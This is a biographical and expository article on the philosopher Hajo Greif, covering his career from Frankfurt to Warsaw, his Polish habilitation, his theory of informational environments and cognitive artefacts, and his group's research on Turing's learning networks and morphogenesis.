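# Hajo Greif: career and work of a philosopher of technology and AI

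## Who is Hajo Greif, and how did he come to Warsaw?

Hajo Greif (born 1968 in Frankfurt am Main) is a German philosopher at the Warsaw University of Technology who writes on cognition, computing and the history of artificial intelligence. His first name in official documents is Hans-Joachim. His profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists his main interests as situated cognition and cognitive artefacts. Situated cognition is the view that thinking depends on a body and its surroundings, and cognitive artefacts are made objects, such as pictures and computers, that support or extend perception, memory or thought. He also works on naturalism in the philosophy of mind, which for him means using evolutionary biology to help explain the mind, and on the early rivalry between AI and cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. He has published two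 books, *Wer spricht im Parlament der Dinge?* (2005) and *Environments of Intelligence* (2017).

Greif spent much of his career in science and technology studies (STS), the social and historical study of how people make and use science and technology. In 2015, he obtained his habilitation in Austria. This is a qualification above the doctorate that universities in Germany, Austria and Poland require or expect for senior academic posts. Candidates usually submit a second book or a comparable body of papers, and reviewers judge whether it is substantial independent research. In 2024, when he already had a permanent post in Warsaw, Greif applied for a second habilitation in Poland.

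### Frankfurt, Darmstadt and Edinburgh

Greif studied philosophy at the Johann Wolfgang Goethe University in Frankfurt, with minors in sociology and cultural anthropology, and received his Magister Artium (a master's degree) with distinction in 1997. The fullest account of his career is *Review of Dr. Hajo Greif's Academic Achievements in the Habilitation Process* by the Warsaw philosopher Marek Pokropski (2025), who reviewed Greif's Polish application. Pokropski reports that Greif's master's thesis was about constructivism in the philosophy of science, broadly the view that scientists partly construct the knowledge they seem to discover.

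After graduating, Greif went to work in the media, which Pokropski describes as leaving academia. However, *Greif, Hajo*, a profile by the Institute for Advanced Studies on Science, Technology and Society (IAS-STS) in Graz, mentions part-time academic activities in the same years, and its list of publications includes two pieces on biodiversity. In 1998, Greif and a working group on biopolitics criticised the concept, and in 1999 he and Doris Dehn discussed theoretical problems in assessing biodiversity.

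He returned to full-time research in 2000 as a doctoral fellow in the graduate school "Technisierung und Gesellschaft" (Technology and Society) at the Technische Universität Darmstadt, which the German Research Foundation funded. In 2001 he was a visiting fellow at the University of Edinburgh's Science Studies Unit, where he worked with David Bloor, a sociologist of science known for arguing that true and false scientific beliefs call for the same kinds of explanation.

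In his dissertation, Greif asked whether things other than humans can act. Its German title means "Who Speaks in the Parliament of Things?" The "parliament of things" is a phrase from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who wanted to include objects among the actors in accounts of science and society. Greif had already written on this dispute within STS in 2002. That November, at a conference in Milwaukee, he compared it with evolutionary biology, where authors write of "selfish" genes in a similar way. He submitted the thesis in August 2003 and received the doctorate in 2004. The Paderborn publisher Mentis published it as a book in 2005, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Hajo Greif*.

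Pokropski dates the Darmstadt fellowship to 2000 to 2004 in one place but says it lasted three years in another. Three years fits better with the Graz profile, since Greif submitted the thesis in the summer of 2003 and had moved to Austria by October.

### Graz, Klagenfurt and Munich

From October 2003 to June 2004, Greif was a fellow at the Graz institute, where his project, "Darwinizing Our Selves", concerned a dispute over human nature. Sociobiologists and scholars in related fields claim Darwin for themselves and define the human condition by fitness to an environment. Their opponents, including many scholars in the humanities and some evolutionary theorists, accept that humans evolved but hold that human nature is irreducibly cultural because human selves are rational and autonomous.

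According to IAS-STS's summary, Greif proposed that both camps misread Darwin. Darwinism had taken the Enlightenment idea of the self, which the culturalists invoke against naturalism, and applied it to living nature. The reductionists had then undermined that idea by extending it to genes. Greif wanted to defend a naturalism that took seriously what Darwinian thinking implies about knowledge and norms. He has kept to a naturalistic approach since, and most of his later work draws on evolutionary biology.

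He stayed in Graz after the fellowship and taught part-time. In 2005 he co-founded a research unit on information and communication technology (ICT), where he got his first experience leading projects. According to the short biography *Hajo Greif* from the Catholic University of Lublin (KUL), the unit belonged to the Interdisciplinary Research Centre for Technology, Work and Culture, and he taught at FH Joanneum, a university of applied sciences.

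In 2009 Greif took a temporary assistant professorship at the University of Klagenfurt, in southern Austria, where he taught philosophy and STS. He and Martin G. Weiss edited the proceedings of the 2012 International Wittgenstein Symposium, published in 2013 as *Ethics, Society, Politics*.

Greif went to Munich on the first of the two grants he has led, an Erwin Schrödinger Fellowship from the Austrian Science Fund (FWF). The fellowship programme sends researchers from Austria to institutions abroad. His project was titled "From Artificial to Ambient Intelligence". Ambient intelligence means surroundings with built-in computers and sensors, such as a room that adjusts itself to the people in it. Greif studied these "smart environments" at the Munich Center for Technology in Society (MCTS), an STS centre at the Technical University of Munich.

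The grant ran from 1 October 2013 to 30 September 2016, according to FWF's *From Artificial to Ambient Intelligence*. Pokropski gives the same years for the grant but says Greif was in Munich only from 2013 to 2015. The programme can pay for a return phase in Austria after the stay abroad, which may explain the third year.

Pokropski writes that this research formed the basis for Greif's Austrian habilitation. Greif later returned to the Munich centre as a senior researcher and lecturer, and also helped develop the curriculum and select candidates.

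### Warsaw and the Turing project

Greif joined the Warsaw University of Technology in 2018 as a research assistant professor. He divided his time between Warsaw and Munich for two years. In June 2020 the Warsaw position became full-time and permanent, more than two decades after his first degree.

He belongs to a research group there made up of philosophers of mathematics, computer science and cognition, and people who study AI and its history. According to Warsaw University of Technology's *Philosophy of Computing*, one of the group's central aims is to define "computing" and "computation" more precisely, since people in these fields use the terms in different senses. The members ask, for instance, how to define the natural numbers, what separates standard from non-standard computation, and how human calculation relates to machine calculation. Paula Quinon, another member, has led her own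 grant on how people conceive of natural numbers. Greif approaches the group's subject through biology and the history of AI.

His second grant came from Poland's National Science Centre (NCN), in the nineteenth round of its OPUS programme. Its title, "Turing, Ashby, and 'the Action of the Brain'", quotes a 1946 letter from Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical ground for the computer, to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics. In it, Turing suggested that Ashby use a digital computer to model the action of the brain. Greif pointed out in the project's Polish summary, *Turing, Ashby i „aktywność mózgu”*, that scholars had cited and briefly discussed the letter but had hardly compared the two men's ideas. Although Turing and Ashby knew each other and had similar interests, later writers tend to present them as the leading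 figures of two competing programmes, Turing for AI and Ashby for cybernetics.

Greif expected a closer comparison to bear on a dispute in present-day cognitive science. Some researchers build formal models of thought, as is traditional in AI. Their critics reply that thinking depends on a body in an environment, which formal models leave out. In the summary that NCN published, this opposition is described as "seemingly strict, and intellectually sterile", and the project was meant to help resolve it.

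Greif had the plan before he received the Polish grant. In *The Action of the Brain* (2018), a conference chapter on the same two men, he acknowledged that the text had developed out of a research proposal then under review at the Austrian Science Fund. His affiliations at the time were the Munich centre and Klagenfurt's philosophy department. The plan later went ahead with Polish money in Warsaw, where he had since found a permanent post.

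The National Science Centre awarded the grant in November 2020. It came to PLN 767,130, roughly €170,000 at the exchange rate of the time and more than three times the sum of Quinon's grant. It paid for a three-year postdoctoral position among other things. Three people carried the project:

| Person | Role in the grant |
|---|---|
| Hajo Greif | Principal investigator |
| Paweł Stacewicz | Co-investigator |
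| Adam Kubiak | Postdoctoral researcher |

Stacewicz, an assistant professor in Greif's department, has a first degree in engineering and a doctorate. He has written about what he calls the informational worldview, a philosophical interpretation of concepts from computer science.

Sources differ on when the project ended. Warsaw University of Technology's notice, *NCN Grant »Turing, Ashby, and ›the Action of the Brain‹«*, gives three years, 2021 to 2023, while Pokropski gives 2021 to 2024. An extension would explain the difference, since the notice was written during the project and Pokropski wrote after it ended, but neither source mentions one.

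### A second habilitation

The University of Klagenfurt granted Greif his habilitation in 2015, five years before he settled in Warsaw. With it came the title of Privatdozent, which in Austria means that a university has authorised a scholar to teach a subject independently. His revised habilitation thesis became *Environments of Intelligence*, a book about how tools change the information people get from their surroundings.

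In Poland, by contrast, the habilitation is an academic degree, *doktor habilitowany*, provided for in the higher education act, and holders put "dr hab." before their names. For Greif's Austrian title to count as this degree, a Polish authority had to recognise it as equivalent, and the Polish National Agency for Academic Exchange (NAWA) refused. According to Pokropski, the agency's reason was that Austria awards no degrees above the doctorate. The Austrian habilitation was therefore not a degree that NAWA could match with the Polish one. On this account, NAWA refused because of the qualification's legal category, not because of the quality of Greif's work.

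The distinction matters for a career in Poland. An undated staff list on the page of Warsaw University of Technology's Department of Philosophy and Ethics in Administration includes five people with the rank of professor or university professor. All five have the letters "DSc", a common English rendering of the Polish habilitation. Greif is listed as an assistant professor with a PhD.

He decided to go through the Polish procedure from the beginning. His application (Greif 2024, *Wniosek*) is dated 30 September 2024. He addressed it to the Faculty of Philosophy of the Pontifical University of John Paul II in Kraków, through the Council of Scientific Excellence, the state body in Warsaw that receives such applications. He enclosed the Austrian habilitation certificate with a sworn translation and the agency's decision against recognising it, so the Kraków faculty knew of the earlier qualification.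 He also enclosed an *autoreferat*, the candidate's own account of his work, which he had written in English. He added a Polish translation because the procedure requires one, and noted that the English text prevails in cases of doubt.

The achievement he put forward consists of the book *Environments of Intelligence* and four journal articles, under the theme "Informational environments as evolutionary scaffolds: the natural history of cognitive artefacts". The articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. One contains an early version of one of the book's chapters, and the other three came out after the book.

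This choice raised a difficulty, because the book goes back to the thesis that had already earned Greif the Austrian title. Pokropski found the submission connected to the original work but distinct enough to count as a new achievement "rather than a mere resubmission". Three of the four articles support his view, since Greif published them between 2019 and 2022, well after Klagenfurt's decision. However, Pokropski doubted that one of those three, on biological categories in the theory of meaning, had much to do with the common theme.

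*Review in the Habilitation Proceedings*, a 2026 article on the law, explains that under the higher education act, reviewers in a Polish habilitation must assess whether the candidate's achievements meet the statutory requirements. The reviewers sit on a committee that draws heavily on other universities. For example, on 17 November 2025 the philosophy council of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań appointed a committee for Stacewicz with a chair from Toruń, a secretary from Poznań, and reviewers from Lublin and Szczecin, among others (Uniwersytet im. Adama Mickiewicza w Poznaniu, 2025).

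Pokropski signed his review of Greif on 25 April 2025. He counted 15 journal articles and 21 book chapters besides the books, and gave weight to the two grants and the range of disciplines Greif draws on. He had reservations about the book, chiefly about its clarity and its definition of a cognitive artefact, but concluded that Greif had met the requirements of the act and that the faculty should admit him to the next stages of the procedure.

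The outcome of Greif's habilitation is not in the public record. The only review found is Pokropski's, which is favourable but does not decide the result by itself.

Greif's titles on official pages also don't show whether Kraków has granted him the degree. The Philosophy of Computing group's page lists him as "PhD, Hab. Research Assistant Professor", but the "Hab." may well refer to the Austrian title. The National Science Centre's summary of the Turing project already listed him as "dr hab.", and he had applied for that grant in 2020, four years before he applied to Kraków.

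### Present post

Greif works in the Department of Philosophy and Ethics in Administration, part of the university's Faculty of Administration and Social Sciences. According to KUL, he has been preparing another book, *Organic Forms and the Adaptive Mind*.

Greif has taught since 2007. By the spring of 2025 he had given more than thirty courses at various universities, on the philosophy of science and technology, data and society, AI, ethics, and topics that span philosophy and biology. Few students in his current department at Warsaw University of Technology are philosophers by training. According to the newest version of its page, *Department of Philosophy and Ethics in Administration*, the department offers courses on core topics in philosophy to administration students in its own faculty and to students in the science and engineering faculties. Its subjects range from legal reasoning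 to the philosophy of physics, and include theories of computation and transparency in artificial intelligence, on both of which Greif has published.

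## What does Greif say tools do to the mind?

Greif holds that tools change how people think mainly by changing what information people can get from their surroundings. He made the full argument in *Environments of Intelligence* (Routledge, 2017), which is free to read online. His interest in how things affect people is older and began with the question of whether things can act.

### Can things act?

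Greif wrote his dissertation on non-human agency. The best-known advocate of this idea is Bruno Latour, who developed actor-network theory with Michel Callon and others in the 1980s. Latour was reacting to sociologists of science such as David Bloor, Greif's host in Edinburgh. Latour objected that they explained science by what people think, say and do, and gave the material world only a vague role as a constraint.

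Latour's remedy was to describe people and things in the same terms. A microbe, a door closer or a laboratory instrument is an actor if it changes the state of something else. He thinks the division between nature and society results from many such effects, so sociologists shouldn't assume it at the start. In *Objekte, die urteilen*, Scott Lash describes the political side of Latour's view, which is that people can come to recognise the rights, autonomy and agency of objects once they see that modern classifications never matched what happened in practice.

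Greif continued the dissertation's line of thought in a 2006 chapter, *Vom Verschwinden der Theorie in der Akteur-Netzwerk-Theorie* ("On the Disappearance of Theory in Actor-Network Theory"). He reads Latour as concerned with how things resist what people try to do and how people can learn from that resistance, not with whether laboratory instruments have intentions. One of his examples is the mass slaughter of cattle during the BSE epidemic, on which Latour commented with the slogan "Don't call the police". The slaughter left the cause of the problem untouched, and people missed a chance to find new ways of acting because they treated the trouble only as something to suppress.

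However, Greif found actor-network theory impossible to pin down as a theory. Latour's actors are sometimes units in the analysis of texts and sometimes bundles of force. Latour sets out to treat people and things equally, but the humans in his case studies keep control throughout. Greif argued that the vagueness is deliberate and explains the theory's success. Nobody can refute a theory that makes no definite claims, and sociologists, philosophers and environmental activists can each take from it what they need. He proposed reading it as a literary aid to the imagination, close to Jacques Derrida's deconstruction. He thought it was good at raising questions but preferred rational argument for answering them, at least for anyone who thinks that arguments should count in politics.

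Jan-Hendrik Passoth, writing in the same volume, warned against grouping Latour with relativists and quoted a book in which Latour calls deconstruction something "to be overcome". This is evidence against Greif's reading, but it isn't conclusive, because Greif complained that Latour's statements about his own position contradict one another. Greif's reading is also hard to test, since any denial by Latour can be read as more irony.

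Bloor had suggested that Greif compare Latour with Richard Dawkins, the zoologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Greif set out Dawkins's argument in *Dawkins and Latour* (2005). Genes copy themselves and help build bodies, and different versions of a gene produce slightly different bodies or behaviour. A version is "selfish" if its effect helps it spread faster than its rivals, whatever this does for the individual animal. An animal's sacrifice can therefore make evolutionary sense, because it may help copies of the same gene in other animals.

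Dawkins acknowledges that selfishness is a metaphor and says biologists can translate it back into the language of cause and effect. Greif doubted that they can. He followed the philosopher Mary Hesse, who held that a successful metaphor changes a science's whole frame of reference, so that scientists cannot simply return to the old vocabulary.

Greif found a further parallel in how Dawkins and Latour treat meaning. Since Franz Brentano, philosophers have usually started with intentionality, the mind's capacity to be directed at things, and used it to explain the meaning of words. Dawkins and Latour instead start with meaning, and don't require a speaker to intend it. Dawkins describes genes as encoding traits, and Latour describes actors as defining one another through their effects. Greif did not accept these descriptions as literally true. He thought that talk of agency helps researchers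 describe changing processes they don't yet understand, and he called animism "a valid cognitive strategy".

### Information before minds

Greif opens *Environments of Intelligence* with a quotation from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote that human behaviour looks complex largely because the human environment is complex. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had attacked this as a low view of human beings. Greif prefers to read it as a claim about how much the environment contributes to thought.

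The environment contributes natural information. Deer tracks carry the information that a deer has passed, whether or not anybody sees them. The concept comes from the American philosopher Fred Dretske, whose *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) adapted a theory that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver had written for telecommunications. In that theory, the amount of information depends on how many possibilities an event rules out. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one of eight equally likely outcomes carries three bits, one of sixteen carries four, and an event that was certain to happen carries none.

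Information can also get lost between the source and the receiver, and noise can add signals that the source never produced. If half the information disappears at random, the source has to produce at least twice as many bits. These ideas don't require a sender who means something, so they also apply to tracks and weather.

Philosophers disagree about how dependable the link between a sign and its source must be. Dretske thought it had to follow from laws of nature. Ruth Millikan, who explains meaning through evolution, and others after her replied that natural information is local and a matter of probability. Greif defends Dretske's view that the link is lawful, but concedes to his critics that it holds only within a particular domain. A hoofprint may indicate deer in a wood where no other animal leaves one like it, but indicate much less where goats also graze. Pokropski takes Greif's position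 to require a rough regularity rather than a strict law.

Natural information is objective on this view, but its use depends on the animal. Greif quotes a well-known description by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues of the frog, which will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move but will leap at any small object that moves like an insect. Frogs and humans can share the same stretch of river, but being in water is normal for a frog, while for a person it may mean having gone swimming or slipped off the bank.

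Greif turned to the psychologist James Gibson to explain how animals pick up information. Gibson held that the light reaching a moving animal already specifies its surroundings, and that the animal perceives affordances, the possibilities for action that things offer. For instance, a branch offers a bird a place to perch. David Marr's computational theory, by contrast, treats seeing as information processing inside the head.

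In the abstract of his 2019 article on illusions, Greif wrote that Gibson hardly said what this information is and didn't clearly separate illusions from mistakes about affordances. In the book, Greif uses Dretske's concept of information to fill the first gap. In the article, he treats illusions as products of what an environment affords and argues that they can be useful because they simplify decisions. Pokropski found this account too general, since some illusions come from neurological damage. He also wondered how it would apply to virtual reality, which Greif discusses elsewhere in the book.

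### Informational environments

Greif's main original concept is the informational environment. In plain terms, he defines it (p. 97) as everything near an organism that varies regularly with conditions somewhere else and that the organism can detect. Smoke behind a hill is part of a person's informational environment because smoke goes with fire and people can see the smoke. Something that doesn't meet both requirements may still be in the person's surroundings, but it isn't part of their informational environment.

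Informational environments include signals as well as natural signs. Birds give warning calls and many mammals mark their territory, and animals can use such signals to cooperate or deceive. By producing them, animals change the informational environments of others.

People change their environments with technology. A device can do this without being intelligent, by bringing in information that was out of reach or presenting familiar information in a new form. Greif's later examples include robots, the online world Second Life and augmented reality, in which a computer adds images to a person's view of real surroundings. To check his ideas about such devices, he interviewed nine specialists in computer science, robotics and ergonomics in Munich. He argues that people "naturalise" such changes, meaning that they accommodate the new elements in how they perceive and act.

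### When is a thing part of the mind?

In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind hypothesis, the idea that outside things people depend on to think might be parts of their minds. In their best-known example, a man with memory loss looks up an address in his notebook the way other people recall one from memory, and Clark and Chalmers count the notebook as part of his mind.

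Greif took up the hypothesis in "What is the extension of the extended mind?", a journal article printed in 2017 that is a slightly longer version of the book's seventh chapter. He asked exactly how an organism and an outside thing must be coupled, and which things are the best examples. His answer uses evolutionary history. Biologists often explain what a trait is for by the effect that kept it in existence. For example, animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because they make noise. Greif applied this kind of explanation to things outside the body and combined it with niche construction, the idea that organisms alter the surroundings to which they and their descendants then adapt.

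Greif distinguishes a weak and a strong sense in which an outside thing can be constitutive for an organism. He accepts that electric light and mechanical clocks are constitutive in the weak sense. To be constitutive in the strong sense, a thing must be crucial to something vital that the organism does, and biologists must be unable to explain what the organism's own traits are for without mentioning it. A spider's web is one example, because nobody could explain the spider's silk glands without it. Greif's leading example among human artefacts is language, if language counts as an artefact.

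The distinction narrows the extended mind hypothesis. A notebook can matter a great deal to its owner without having the same relation to human memory that a web has to a spider.

### Finding the way

Greif says that cognitive artefacts help people think in the way that tools and machines help them do physical work. They make information more accessible. The information they provide must either converge with natural information or be isomorphic to it (have the same structure). They may also introduce new ways of collecting, structuring and presenting information, influence what their users want to do, or alter their users' informational environments.

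His main example is the picture. Following Gibson, he argues that a picture preserves some of the stable patterns, or invariants, that a person would pick up when looking at the scene. He also gives satellite navigation as an example.

Suppose a hiker navigates by a mountain peak. The peak's direction and apparent size vary regularly with the hiker's position, and the hiker can see both, so the view of the peak is part of the hiker's informational environment. When fog hides the peak, the view is no longer part of that environment. The peak is still there, but the hiker can't detect anything that varies with it.

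The hiker could also use a satellite navigation device. Satellite signals reach the hillside even in fog, and their timing varies with position. Humans can't sense these signals, but the device converts them into a dot on a map. The dot meets both parts of the definition because it moves as the hiker moves and the hiker can see it. In clear weather the dot and the peak indicate the same position, which is an example of convergence. The map is isomorphic to the hillside because places have the same arrangement on both. If cliffs reflect the signals, the dot may jump about, which is an example of noise.

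The device has the further effects of collecting and displaying information in a new way and perhaps altering the hiker's plans, since a walk in fog now seems reasonable. A hiker who watches the screen may also stop looking out for peaks. However, the device is constitutive at most in the weak sense, because people could find their way long before there were satellites, and biologists can explain what that ability is for without mentioning satellites.

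### Language and the oldest markings

Two later articles deal with artefacts that may have shaped human thinking much more deeply. In "Adaptation and its Analogues" (2021), Greif discussed biosemantics, a programme associated with Millikan that explains the meaning of words and thoughts by the effects for which they have been reproduced. He thought its supporters were vague about how far the comparison with biological selection goes. According to Pokropski, Greif holds that the functions of language are linked to cognitive traits but do not serve biological needs. Language and cognition evolved together, and Greif prefers an account of this in which biology and culture influence each other to one that ranks biology above culture.

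The other article, "Likeness-Making and the Evolution of Cognition" (published online in 2021), is about geometric patterns that early humans engraved on shell and bone. In *Scaffolds of Cognitive Evolution*, the abstract of a talk on the same subject, Greif notes that the oldest are up to 500,000 years old. They were apparently no use as tools, and they don't depict anything.

Greif started from the philosopher Ian Hacking's conjecture that making likenesses played a part in the origin of language, and gave abstract patterns an important role in his own version. Others can recognise and copy a regular pattern. As people pass it on, they come to share rules about its form, and shared rules are one of the things symbols need. Some ability to use symbols may therefore have been developing before anyone made a picture that looked like its subject. This would place its beginnings with *Homo erectus*,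 well before modern humans.

Pokropski, who says he is no expert on the period, found the article thought-provoking but questioned this last step. Shared rules of form could prepare the way for pictures, which resemble what they stand for. But symbols such as words are linked to their objects arbitrarily, and Greif had not explained where these conventions came from. The engravings do not provide enough evidence to settle the question, since people may have faithfully copied a pattern that stood for nothing.

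### Objections to the theory

Millikan praised *Environments of Intelligence* on its cover as "an absorbing volume". She had given Greif criticism of central parts of the manuscript, and the book draws on her work even where it sides with Dretske. In a longer and more critical review for the habilitation, Pokropski called the project bold but was not fully convinced that Greif had carried it out.

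His main complaint is that the definition of a cognitive artefact is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because, as Greif himself says, electric light meets it by being weakly constitutive and having at least one of the further effects. Pokropski thought it odd to call a lamp a cognitive artefact just because it changed how people live, and asked whether a candle or a washing machine would count too. Greif could avoid this by requiring a cognitive artefact to convey information itself, as a clock does, which would exclude lamps because they only make other things visible.

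The definition is too narrow because it leaves out mathematical graphs. A graph of a function helps people think, but it corresponds to a mathematical object, which tracks or weather could not indicate. Many conventional symbols raise the same difficulty. So does language, which Greif treats as a cognitive artefact in the 2021 article, although most words neither resemble what they stand for nor share its structure. Pokropski suggested that Greif develop a typology of cognitive artefacts, which seems the natural solution because pictures, clocks and words help people in different ways.

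Most of the book's examples are digital, and Greif admits that the selection is one-sided. On page 148 he defends it by pointing to "the profoundness and systematicity of the modifications of informational relations to our environments" that digital technology brings. Pokropski found this weak. Writing, the printing press, radio and photography also changed people's access to information profoundly and systematically. Writing is an especially strong counterexample, because it let people consult the words of the dead and of strangers far away. Greif's defense gives a reason to study computers but does not show that they differ in kind from earlier tools.

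Pokropski's remaining objections concern the mind. He thought Greif claimed that intentionality has a natural explanation but didn't really argue for it. Greif treats intentionality as a higher-level phenomenon that rests on natural information. Some enactivists, who hold that cognition arises from an organism's bodily activity, instead find a basic form of intentionality in how organisms deal with their surroundings. Pokropski thought Greif should have discussed this view.

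Greif also tries to do without mental representations, inner states that stand for things. Pokropski suspected that isomorphism reintroduces them, since a picture that shares the structure of a scene is already a kind of representation. He added that some thinking, such as mental imagery, is hard to explain without them. For example, the hiker who plans the next day's route in bed, with the device switched off, is thinking about a path while receiving no information from it.

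In the book's opening chapter, Greif accepts that human thought can partly go beyond what the environment provides. He claims only that perceiving and acting came first in evolution and remain the basis of the rest. That may be true, but it does not explain how the hiker can think about the path.

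## What did Greif and his colleagues find in Turing's biology?

Alan Turing approached biology in two different ways. In 1948 he described networks of simple units that could learn, and in 1952 he published a mathematical theory of morphogenesis, the growth of pattern and form in living things. Greif and his Warsaw colleagues ask how the two fit together and whether Turing thought that living things and minds are machines. They conclude that he looked for mechanical explanations wherever he could but never claimed that such explanations cover everything. Greif came to the subject through the Turing test.

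### The Turing test as a demonstration

In Turing's imitation game of 1950, now better known as the Turing test, a machine has to pass as a human being in conversation. In *Laws of Form and the Force of Function* (2012), Greif argued that Turing intended the game neither as a definition of intelligence nor as a way to detect it, though many readers have taken it that way. In a BBC broadcast of January 1952, Turing said he saw no need to agree on a definition of thinking. He wanted to separate the properties of a brain that matter from those that don't, such as having "the consistency of cold porridge". To avoid begging the question, he suggested calling the machines that pass "Grade A" machines.

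Greif reads the imitation game as a demonstration of how widely Turing's computational method applies. The method breaks a problem down into a finite number of exact, elementary steps that a machine, or a person with pencil and paper, could carry out. Turing worked it out in 1936 for a question in logic and later tried it on organic growth, networks of nerve cells and conversation.

Greif compares the game to a flight simulator, which gives pilots a realistic impression of flying but doesn't reproduce the structure of an aeroplane. To help explain human thought, a simulation would have to capture some of the inner workings of thought, and Turing offered no theory of the abilities behind conversation. The broadcast directly supports the claim that Turing wasn't defining intelligence. Greif's claim that Turing mainly wanted to show the power of computation is a reconstruction, and Turing did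 call his proposal a test in the same broadcast.

Greif then borrows biology's distinction between homology and analogy. A human hand and a bat's wing are homologous because both descend from a limb of a common ancestor. Eyes and a bat's echolocation are analogous because both help an animal find its way, although they work differently. Critics who dismiss any machine as a gimmick, however well it performs, are in effect asking for homology, which no machine could have with a human being. Greif thinks they should ask whether a machine's functions are analogous to a human's, which good conversation alone does not establish.

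He therefore proposed a cooperative version of the test. A person and a machine work on a shared task, and neither gains by deceiving or unmasking the other. Whenever the machine fails to communicate well enough for the task, a slightly different mechanism replaces the one responsible. Over many rounds, the surviving patterns would acquire the function of coordinating action, which Greif takes to be a function of human communication too. But if very different mechanisms can serve one function, as his own example of the bat suggests, a successful machine might reveal little about how people communicate.

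### Turing and Ashby

In a 1946 letter to Ashby, Turing explained why he thought a digital computer could model the brain. Ashby had described how a system might try out different behaviours and keep those that work. Turing replied that the ACE, the early computer he was working on, could do this too, because it could imitate any other machine given suitable instructions.

Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that restores its own balance. Like a thermostat, it counteracts changes in its surroundings. A thermostat wired backwards would keep heating a hot room, but the homeostat can change its own settings. When a disturbance pushes one of its variables past a threshold, it switches to new settings at random, and keeps doing so until the variables are stable again. Greif explains that Ashby modelled this on Darwinian evolution. The random settings correspond to variation, the demands of the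 environment to natural selection, and stability to fitness.

Turing and Ashby therefore used models differently. Turing's models were formal descriptions that a computer could process, and in them he mostly treated the brain as a self-contained system with inputs and outputs. Ashby's model was a physical device whose disturbances and corrections corresponded to those of an organism in its environment. This contrast alone doesn't show that Turing stands for symbolic AI and Ashby for the view that thinking depends on a body.

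Greif objects that Turing's most developed model outside computer science, the theory of morphogenesis, was about bodies, while Ashby put his theory in mathematical terms and took the organic basis of learning largely for granted. In *Turing, Ashby, and “the Action of the Brain”*, the English summary of his grant project, Greif adds that neither man showed much interest in how people represent the world in symbols. These points break up the neat division, but one real difference remains, since Ashby built the environment into his model and Turing mostly left it unspecified. Greif suggests that this may be the first sign of the later split between AI and cybernetics.

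They also relied on different biologists. Turing followed the Scottish zoologist D'Arcy Thompson, who argued in *On Growth and Form* (1917) that physical forces and mathematical regularities determine which forms an organism can take. Thompson thought natural selection only weeds out the unfit. Greif's example is the sunflower, whose florets follow the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8..., each the sum of the previous two). A square grid of florets might serve the plant just as well, but growth cannot produce one. Greif regards the two approaches as compatible, because laws of form can limit the variants on which selection acts.

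### Networks that training organises

In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing described networks of simple units with largely random connections, which he called unorganised machines. Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif (2024), in *Was Turing a (Computational) Mechanist?*, explain how they work. Each unit has two inputs and is always in state 0 or 1. At each step, its state becomes 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

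Suppose a network has three units, A, B and C, and each receives the states of the other two. The units start at 1, 0 and 0. A has the inputs 0 and 0, so it becomes 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. B and C each have the inputs 1 and 0, so they become 1 − 1 × 0 = 1. All the inputs are now 1, so every unit becomes 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. From then on the network alternates between all ones and all zeros.

In one type of unorganised machine, each connection contains a small circuit that outside signals can switch on or off. Suppose that a connection delivers a constant 1 when it is off, and that a trainer switches off the one from B to C. C's new state is then simply 1 minus the state of A. From the same starting point, the network now settles down after a single step:

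| Step | A, B, C with all connections on | A, B, C with B-to-C off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

A trainer who wanted a steady output would keep this change. Turing hoped that rewards and punishments could educate a large network in this way, and he wrote that an infant's cortex is an unorganised machine. As a claim about anatomy this is wrong, because the brain is highly organised from the start. *Eco-Cognitive Computationalism* reads Turing more charitably, as meaning that an infant has not yet been educated.

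Turing thought that an intelligent machine would need both discipline and initiative. Discipline comes from training and would turn the network into a universal machine, which can carry out any program. Initiative involves searching, which includes posing new problems, trying out connections at random and drawing on what others know. According to *The New Machine*, this was a dilemma for Turing, because a machine with initiative must risk making mistakes.

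### Chemicals that form patterns

The 1952 theory addresses a puzzle about embryos. How can tissue that is the same everywhere develop stripes in some places or tentacles in others? Turing proposed that chemicals he called morphogens react with one another and diffuse through the tissue. In the basic case there are two. The activator, *u*, promotes its own production and that of the inhibitor, *v*, which destroys *u*. Greif, Kubiak and Stacewicz (2023), in *Turing’s Biological Philosophy*, write the model as two equations:

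∂*u*/∂*t* = *f*(*u*, *v*) + *D*ᵤΔ*u*

∂*v*/∂*t* = *g*(*u*, *v*) + *D*ᵥΔ*v*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the concentrations change. The functions *f* and *g* give the effect of the reactions, and the last terms give the effect of diffusion, which moves each chemical from where there is more of it to where there is less.

Diffusion usually evens out differences, as when ink spreads in water, but Turing found that it can also increase them. In his simplified example, the reactions produce *u* at the rate 5*u* − 6*v* + 1 and *v* at the rate 6*u* − 7*v* + 1. If both concentrations are 1 in two neighbouring cells, both rates are 0 and nothing changes.

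Now suppose that a chance disturbance raises *u* to 1.06 and *v* to 1.02 in the first cell, and lowers them to 0.94 and 0.98 in the second. Suppose also that *v* passes between cells much more easily, so that the flow is 0.5 times the difference in concentration for *u* and 4.5 times for *v*. The first cell then changes as follows:

| First cell | *u* | *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1.06 | 1.02 |
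| Production per unit of time | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Flow into the second cell | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Net change | +0.12 | +0.04 |

If the cells were sealed off from each other, *v* would build up and bring both concentrations back to 1. With diffusion, most of the new *v* escapes while most of the new *u* stays behind. Each surplus grows at a rate of twice its current size per unit of time, so a tiny difference soon becomes a large one. In the second cell, deficits grow at the same rate.

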